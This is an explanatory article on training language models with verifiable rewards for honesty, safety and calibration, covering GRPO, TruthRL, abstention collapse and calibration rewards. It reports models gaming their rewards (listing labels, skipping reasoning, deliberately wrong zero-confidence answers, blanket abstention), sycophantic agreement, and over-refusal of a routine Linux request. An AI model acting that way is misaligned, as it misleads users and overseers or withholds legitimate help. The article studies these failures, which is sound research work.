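# Making honesty, harmlessness and specification compliance into verifiable reward targets

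## Rewards, checkers and what they are asked to check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by rewarding each output according to a check rather than a person's opinion. It spread through the AI industry in 2025 as a way to improve mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run a piece of code. Researchers have since used it to train models to admit when they do not know something, refuse dangerous requests, and follow written rules for their behaviour. Such conduct is harder to check than arithmetic, and much of the difficulty comes from what the check measures.

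### Training by score

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents. They usually then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) works on whole answers. The model writes several outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. RL doesn't require anyone to write the ideal answer, but it does require a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

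Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its rewards on human preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. The reward model can then score any text, and RL trains the first model to produce text that scores highly. This suits a request such as "Explain the concept of opportunity cost", where clarity and completeness matter and there is no single right answer.

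The reward is only a prediction of what people would like, and a model trained hard against it learns to exploit the prediction's errors. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. The preferences themselves can also be faulty. If people reward support and confidence more than accuracy, the model learns to agree with them. In April 2025, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was so agreeable that it responded with admiration when a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet".

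RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the term. An output receives a fixed reward if it passes the check and zero otherwise. Lambert, who worked on that project, recalls that the method was first going to be called RL with "ground truth" rewards. The team preferred "verifiable" because a check does not always need a known answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same test. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts preference tuning, which teaches taste using a learned judge, with RLVR, which teaches judgment using a program.

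The method became famous through *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The team trained a first version, R1-Zero, on two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

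### One training step in numbers

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many of the experiments on honesty and safety also use. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average. For example, suppose the model writes four answers to a question from Lambert's book, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The correct answer is 77.

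| Final answer | Slip in the reasoning | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | none | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 78 | counts 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 75 | leaves out 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 58 | leaves out 19 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25. The last column, the advantage, is each answer's reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the four rewards, here 0.433. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely for similar questions and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the model moves towards the text that ended in 77 and away from the other three. Real training runs are larger. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. Most implementations also limit how far the model can move in one step.

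This arithmetic gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the first answer had reached 77 through two mistakes that cancelled out, training would have made those mistakes more likely along with the result.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group, because every reward's distance from the average is zero. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Similarly, a model that never says "I don't know" in a group of samples cannot learn to say it from that group, however large the reward for saying it.

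The calculation also takes no account of whether the check is correct. Suppose a faulty checker accepts 78 as well. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now reinforces counting 1 as a prime exactly as strongly as it reinforces the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

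### Four kinds of check

"Checker" here means whatever determines whether an output earns the reward. Checkers vary widely in how much judgment they involve, and this section covers them from strictest to loosest.

Comparing an answer with a known one requires the least judgement. A program extracts the final answer and looks for a match with the key. Someone must still decide what counts as a match, since "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses plain string matching for one set of factual questions and, for mathematics, a library that recognises equivalent expressions.

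The next kind of checker is a program that runs on the output without comparing it to a single right answer. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program might confirm that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Other programs measure a property of the text. To stop its model from mixing English and Chinese, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. If the model is an agent, which acts through tools such as a browser or a file system, a script can check the log of its actions. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, is among the most demanding checkers. Gupta and Joshi point out that even Lean can certify only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem someone had in mind.

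A looser check uses a language model as a grader and asks it one narrow question. In the selective-prediction experiments, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received a question, the correct answer and the candidate answer, and had to reply "YES" or "NO". A grader that is given the correct answer has little to decide beyond whether the candidate answer matches it. The researchers withheld the candidate's reasoning so that it could not sway the verdict.

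Where no answer key exists, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of narrow questions. Lambert gives one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its questions include whether the reply names exactly five, which is nearly a matter of counting, and whether it conveys a sense of intrigue, which requires judgment. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for combining the verdicts into one reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things the reply should avoid. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question assigns 5 for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. A reply that tells the user to call an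 ambulance but recommends the unsafe dose earns (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. A reply that does the first two and avoids the third earns 1.

In the loosest check, a grader gives one verdict on whether an answer meets a whole specification, a written document that says how a model should behave. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that such verdicts are noisy because a reply may satisfy some requirements and fail others, yet still gets a single pass or fail. Safety classifiers, which are models that label a reply "safe" or "unsafe", are checks of this kind, and the policy behind the label can be broad. The reviewing prompt in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven areas of concern, including violent crime, privacy and election misinformation. The reviewer, itself a language model, must end with one of two sentences,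 stating either that the response is safe or that it is unsafe.

Researchers apply the word "verifiable" to all four. The selective-prediction paper lists string matching, code execution and the YES-or-NO model together as "verifiers". Zhang, Chen and colleagues call the output of a safety classifier a "verifiable" reward, and so does *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to recover from unsafe reasoning. Others are more careful with the term. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reserves "RLVR" for deterministic checks and calls the domains where rubrics are used "non-verifiable". Plesner and colleagues say "semi-verifiable", and Lambert says "nearly-verifiable". Before *Self-ReSET*, DeepSeek-AI had also trained a safety classifier, on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, but classed it as a "model-based"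 reward, separate from the rule-based ones.

Only the first two kinds are verifiable in the strict sense. A program's verdict follows from a rule that anyone can read, rerun and dispute, while a grader's verdict depends on what it learned in training. Repeatability alone does not make a checker verifiable, because a grader that always picks its most probable word also gives almost the same verdict every time. A strictly verifiable checker can still be inaccurate. A string match against a wrong key is repeatable but always wrong, so the error rate of each kind of checker has to be measured.

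### What the check leaves out

Gupta and Joshi separate the reward the designer intends from the reward the checker actually gives, and note that the designer must choose the intended one. A correct answer of 77 reached through two errors that cancel out deserves its reward if the aim is only to get the right answer, but the same reward is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, even though the checker has not changed. Honesty, harmlessness and compliance with a specification are all aims that go beyond what a checker can verify.

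Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes and not creating false beliefs in others. A witness who is sincerely mistaken is honest but says something false. For a language model, "belief" needs a modest definition, such as the answer the model gives consistently across different wordings when nothing in the prompt favours another. Suppose a model always answers Sydney when asked plainly for the capital of Australia. When a user mentions being sure that it is Canberra, the model answers Canberra, because RLHF left it with a habit of agreeing. This matches the answer key, so the model receives a reward of 1 for flattery. When asked plainly again, it gives its honest answer, Sydney, and receives 0.

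The checker made no mistake in either case. It compared a statement with an answer key, which records facts about the world and not what the model believes. A lucky guess likewise earns as much as knowledge, which is why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Training on true answers may well make a model more truthful. Whether it also becomes more honest depends on whether it says what it believes, which this check doesn't measure.

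Harmlessness means not helping to cause harm. Any harm happens later and elsewhere, so a checker can only examine the reply, where the easiest thing to detect is a refusal. Lambert quotes an exchange from the early years of RLHF in which a user asked how to "kill linux process", a routine operation that stops a running program. The model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". A checker that looked for refusals of requests to kill would have given that reply the highest score, even though it prevented no harm and left the user without help. Refusing a request that deserved an answer is called over-refusal. Lambert cautions against blaming such failures on training alone, since the instructions that a company gives its deployed model also contribute.

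Zhang, Chen and colleagues design the reward to discourage over-refusal. They first sort the training prompts into harmful and benign. A reply to a harmful prompt earns 1 if the classifier labels it safe, while a reply to a benign prompt must also not be a refusal. Under that rule the Linux reply earns 0, provided the question was sorted as benign. The rule removes the incentive to refuse everything, but "safe" still means only that a classifier labeled the text safe.

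A test by the same team suggests that such training may teach models little about the underlying idea of safety. The team took models at successive stages of safety training, showed them answers to jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) and asked whether each answer was safe. The models' own replies to such prompts had become steadily safer during training, but their ability to judge safety got worse throughout for one model of 8 billion parameters and stayed near chance for another of 7 billion. Both models were small, and the correct labels came from another safety classifier, so the test measures agreement between classifiers. Still, a model can evidently get better at producing replies that pass a safety check without getting better at judging which replies are safe.

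With a specification, a model can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. Gupta and Joshi report a clear example from an inductive logic benchmark, where each task presents labelled examples and asks for the general rule behind them. The checker tests only whether the predicted labels are correct. Models trained with RLVR began listing the labels one by one instead of giving a general rule, and one model did so on as many as 74% of the hard tasks. The labels were all correct, but the models had not done what the task asked. Specifications of conduct are open to the same problem. Their writers adopt a rule because following it usually serves some purpose, but the checker tests only whether the model followed the rule.

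### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The listed labels are one example. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a more mundane one, from training that rewarded a correct answer in a prescribed format. The model began to answer immediately with hardly any reasoning, or to put its reasoning outside the tags meant for it.

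A model can hack a reward without intending to. When an output happens to earn the reward by an unintended route, its advantage is positive, and the next batch contains more outputs like it. The model must first find the route by chance often enough for training to reinforce it. That is why Gupta and Joshi distinguish random checker errors, which a model cannot learn to cause, from systematic errors tied to some feature of the output, which it can.

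Researchers disagree about how far strict checks protect against this. Lambert holds that models trained on mathematics and code are robust to over-optimization, which is why most such projects do without a learned reward model. According to Gupta and Joshi, an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal went further and presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that nobody can trick a compiler. But Gupta and Joshi's own survey collects cases in which models got past strict checkers, including the listed labels.

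Part of the disagreement disappears once two faults are separated. A checker can misjudge the property it is meant to check, as when it accepts 78, or it can judge that property correctly when the property itself falls short of the aim. Better engineering reduces the first fault. The second hardly arises for sums of primes, because the correct number is more or less all that anyone wanted, but it is more serious for honesty. The model that said Canberra to please a user did not need to trick the checker, and even a flawless one would have given it full reward.

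## Rewarding "I don't know": TruthRL and three-valued rewards

Right-or-wrong grading gives a language model no incentive to answer "I don't know". That answer scores zero, the same as a wrong one, so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is largely why hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, persist in otherwise capable models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

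Suppose the model's best guess has probability p of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model picks someone's birthday at random. The team looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this grading. The tenth used a rubric under which "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contained falsehoods. A developer who makes a model admit ignorance more often can therefore expect it to fall in the rankings.

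### Putting a price on errors

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering now earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With L = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If its best guess has a 70% chance of being right, answering gains 0.4 points on average with L = 1 and loses 2 with L = 9. Researchers call this threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

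Kalai and colleagues instead derive the penalty from the confidence threshold. They want test-setters to pick a threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. They proposed this for tests, but the same three values can serve as a reward in training.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the three-valued reward with L = 1. It compared this with a binary reward, which gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

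The difference matters when GRPO compares the answers in a group. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention. The binary reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0. The average is −0.5 and the advantages are −1 and +1, so training favours the abstention. If the group also contains a right answer, the binary reward does produce a training signal, but it penalises the wrong answer and the abstention equally.

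The group's average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. When the group includes right answers, an abstention, which scores 0, beats this average only if wrong answers outnumber right ones. GRPO thus applies Chow's rule for L = 1 without separately estimating the model's confidence.

The team trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. It tested them on CRAG and three other question sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged each answer against a reference answer. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the four sets, with no documents to consult:

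| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows "I don't know" | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL with the binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

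Binary RL produced the most right answers but raised the hallucination rate by ten points. TruthRL lost about one point of accuracy and removed more than half of the errors. When the TruthRL model answered, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38% before training. Nearly all of that gain came from better choices about when to answer, not from new knowledge. The supervised method in the third row abstained almost as often but was much worse at selecting which questions to abstain on.

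Two more elaborate rewards did not beat the plain three-valued reward on the team's main measure, accuracy minus hallucination rate. One gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, and the other added a score for reasoning quality. The main measure is the three-valued reward averaged over questions, so the plain version was likely to do well on it.

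The choice of checker mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a stricter, rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Presumably the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so abstaining earned a higher average reward than answering.

### Penalties in the prompt and penalties in training

Telling a model the penalty for errors does not seem to be enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points per error to 11 frontier models of the time, on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with a 10% error rate averages about −9 points per question, while one that always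 abstains scores zero.

In other experiments, models have responded more to penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, though not by the amount that would maximise their score. In another study it cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items under a threshold of only 10%. Models evidently react when told about penalties, but they don't reliably follow the threshold that the penalty implies.

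Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, and trained a separate model for each value of L. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With L = 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. On competition mathematics, with a 4-billion-parameter model, raising L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

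Abstentions from such models are useful for routing. The team gave each puzzle to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one after every "I don't know". This reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

A single model that can adjust to any stated penalty would be more convenient, and Kalai and colleagues had hoped for something like this. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty L during training and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the whole range of L, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. It had mostly learned a fixed level of caution suited to the average penalty.

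### Faulty questions and long answers

Sometimes a model can't answer because the question lacks necessary information. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of sound and faulty problems. On a faulty problem, a bare "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3. To earn the other 0.7, the model had to say what was missing, and a small grader compared its explanation with a reference.

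On their own test set, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly identified the problem in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%. Language models graded the explanations in both training and testing, so these figures depend on which explanations the graders accept.

For sound questions, however, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. This penalty ranks an admission of ignorance below an error, the reverse of TruthRL, but without it the model declined 36.2% of the answerable questions, against 20.4% with it. The model learns to spot a defective question, but guessing is still its best option on a sound question that it can't solve.

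Long answers raise a different difficulty, because a single right-or-wrong verdict has to cover every claim, and a biography may contain dozens. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward. A grader checks the whole reply against passages retrieved from web pages collected in advance for each prompt. The reward is 0 if the grader finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. The paper avoids partial credit because a model can earn it by changing its style. Training with the all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3%, with nearly as many correct claims as before. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a reward that gave partial credit.

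"I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to abstain more and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers. With this reward alone, the easiest way for a model to score well is never to say anything checkable. The team prevented this by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) to the training objective, and by stopping training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The reward also doesn't penalize falsehoods that the retrieved passages don't mention.

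Web search gives a model more information, but the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing convincing. Kalai and colleagues make this point in general terms, and the TruthRL experiments support it. With retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the binary reward still answered 47.7% of questions wrongly. Training with TruthRL instead reduced wrong answers to 18.8%, but also reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 44.4%. Because the documents were already provided, the model only had to decide whether to answer. A search agent must also decide when to stop searching, and a reward for abstaining could teach it to give up too early.

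### Over-abstention

The easiest way to game a reward for abstaining is to abstain every time. This scores 0, which beats any model that loses more points on wrong answers than it gains on right ones. In the logic-puzzle experiments, the model trained with L = 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

The problem can appear at L = 1 as well. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the TruthRL reward to NaturalQuestions and found a much larger drop in accuracy than Wei and colleagues had. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained on 83% of questions. In one run with small batches, abstention reached 100% and learning stopped, because a group of identical answers provides no training signal. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups that provide any signal about abstaining contain only abstentions and errors. These groups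 push the model towards abstaining before it has had time to improve its answers.

Their fix makes the reward depend on the group of samples. If at least one sample is right, the method treats the question as solvable and gives right answers a reward of 1 and both errors and abstentions −1. If no sample is right, abstaining earns 1 and an error −1. To keep the model out of the trap, a first stage of training uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward on half of the data. When that stage used all of the data, the model permanently stopped abstaining, because it no longer produced any "I don't know" for the second stage to reinforce.

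The last column compares the NaturalQuestions results in Chow's terms. It gives the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the score for L = 1.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
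| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL recovers many right answers but also brings back errors, and for Qwen the extra errors outnumber the extra right answers. Gao and colleagues report that their method clearly wins on a reliability score that penalizes abstaining more heavily. The definition of "solvable" may partly explain the extra errors. If one sample in eight is right, abstaining earns the same −1 as an error, so the model maximizes its reward by guessing at a question it usually gets wrong. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a smoother adjustment, in which the reward for abstaining falls from 1 when every attempt fails, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed.

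Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may fail to recover once it has stopped answering. The reward's push on the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers, so it shrinks to nothing as a approaches zero. They prove that the KL penalty's pull towards the model's original behaviour contains the same factor and therefore fades too. The drift towards abstaining starts if answering every training question would lose points on average. It spreads to easy questions because all questions share some of the machinery that decides whether to answer.

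In an experiment by Che and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B quickly stopped answering questions it could answer. Across 500 such questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore caused it to stop answering the easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

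GRPO adds a further distortion because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of three abstentions and one wrong answer, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1 when L = 1, and 0, 0, 0 and −9 when L = 9, but the wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 in both cases. When answers are this rare, the size of the penalty cancels out and the effective threshold returns to one half, whatever threshold the designer chose. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without that division, which may be why their different penalties produced such different models.

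Che and colleagues suggest removing abstention from training. The model would answer every question and state its probability of being right, and the developer would apply Chow's threshold only at deployment. They see no contradiction with TruthRL's success, because TruthRL used L = 1, where the cancelled penalty makes no difference, and its training questions may not have been hard enough on average to start the slide. In their experiments, the model had to choose between answering and refusing in the first word of its reply, and they did not test freely worded refusals.

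### From admitting ignorance to honesty

Like other checks against an answer key, these rewards don't depend on what the model believes. The model that firmly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is again an example. Under the three-valued reward, its answer earns −1 and an occasional "I don't know" earns 0, so "I don't know" becomes more common. The model ends up stating fewer falsehoods, but it is no more honest than before, because it claims not to know when it has a definite, mistaken belief.

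A model can also give a correct answer that its evidence doesn't support. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It found nothing about this in its documents and concluded that the answer was zero. The judge rightly marked this correct, because Lizzo has never won the award, but a more candid reply would have said that the documents didn't settle the question. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy" that leaves out hedged answers and degrees of error.

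The effects of this training carry over to some other tasks. After training on CRAG, Llama-3.1-8B answered 12.7% of school mathematics problems incorrectly, down from 16.3%, and its accuracy rose slightly. But in tests by Gao and colleagues, a Llama model trained with the same reward on factual questions began to abstain on 28.1% of a set of reasoning tasks, and its accuracy on them fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

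All of this evidence comes from questions of fact, mathematics, logic and medicine, where a model fails to give a true answer mainly because it can't find one. None of the experiments tested a model that had the answer and a reason to conceal it, such as a user who wanted to hear something else or a mistake of its own to report. In that case "I don't know" could be a lie, and the three-valued reward would score it as an ordinary abstention.

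## Rewarding accurate confidence: calibration rewards

A reward for saying "I don't know" only teaches a model to tell whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer often needs to know how likely it is to be right, because an answer with a 55% chance calls for more checking than one with a 95% chance. Calibration rewards train the model to answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

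RL that rewards only correct answers tends to make models overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024 throughout training. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They attribute this to the reward, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct output. The model learns to concentrate its probability in this way, and does so even on questions where the output it favours is wrong.

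### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

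p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the subtracted square is zero only when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true confidence. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If the model's answer has an 80% chance of being right (p = 0.8), reporting a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.64 on average, reporting 1 earns 0.60, and reporting 0.5 earns 0.55. If the model switched to an answer with a 30% chance of being right, it could earn at most 0.09 on average.

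The reward also favours models that can tell easy questions from hard ones. A model that gets 60% of questions right could report a confidence of 0.6 every time, which would be perfectly calibrated and earn 0.36 on average. If it instead reported 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, it would earn 0.60.

### Two rewards that pay for wrong answers

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward. An honest answer with an 80% chance of being right would score −0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with confidence 0 would score 0, the maximum.

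Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve this. The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for stating the true probability. Another is the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table gives the expected reward under three schemes when the model states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier score alone | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
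|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than an honest attempt at a hard question. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, put the break-even point at about a 65% chance of answering correctly. Even the Brier score needs the right weight. If it counts twice as much as correctness, deliberate errors earn more than honest attempts on any question where the model's chance of answering correctly is below 50%.

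Damani and colleagues prove the general condition that the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as any amount by which the scoring rule penalises a right answer more than a wrong one at the same confidence q. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough.

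Models do learn these exploits. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with ordinary RL and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It began giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. They also tested the logarithmic version on a game with five options, where the model had to predict the next draw after seeing at most five earlier ones. The model trained with this version nearly always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0. The prompt had mentioned that it could do this, which made the exploit easy to find, but a model trained with RLCR on the same prompt kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic version did not collapse on real questions from HotpotQA.

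Tan and colleagues later found the exploit on real questions too, when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on correctness plus the logarithmic score. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, accuracy was 20.2% on easy questions and 2.0% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training on correctness alone. Accuracy fell much less on two other sets. The calculated threshold fits this pattern, because only on the two badly affected sets was the success rate below 65% even for easy questions. Some of the answers marked wrong were "Unknown" with confidence 0, so the exploit can look like modesty. Under RLCR's reward, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

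The logarithmic score is still usable with precautions. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward for stated confidence on this score. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of the exploit when they cut the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its weight, and they suggest keeping stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1.

### Accuracy and calibration in tests

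Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts. They also trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The "other tests" are six question sets unlike the HotpotQA training data and five unlike the mathematics data.

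| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

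After ordinary RL on HotpotQA, the model had an error of 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming certainty every time. Its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. It had not been trained to state its confidence, and the team asked for it only during testing. With RLCR, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 69% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

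The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an error of only 0.09 without writing an analysis. With other models, RLCR cut the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

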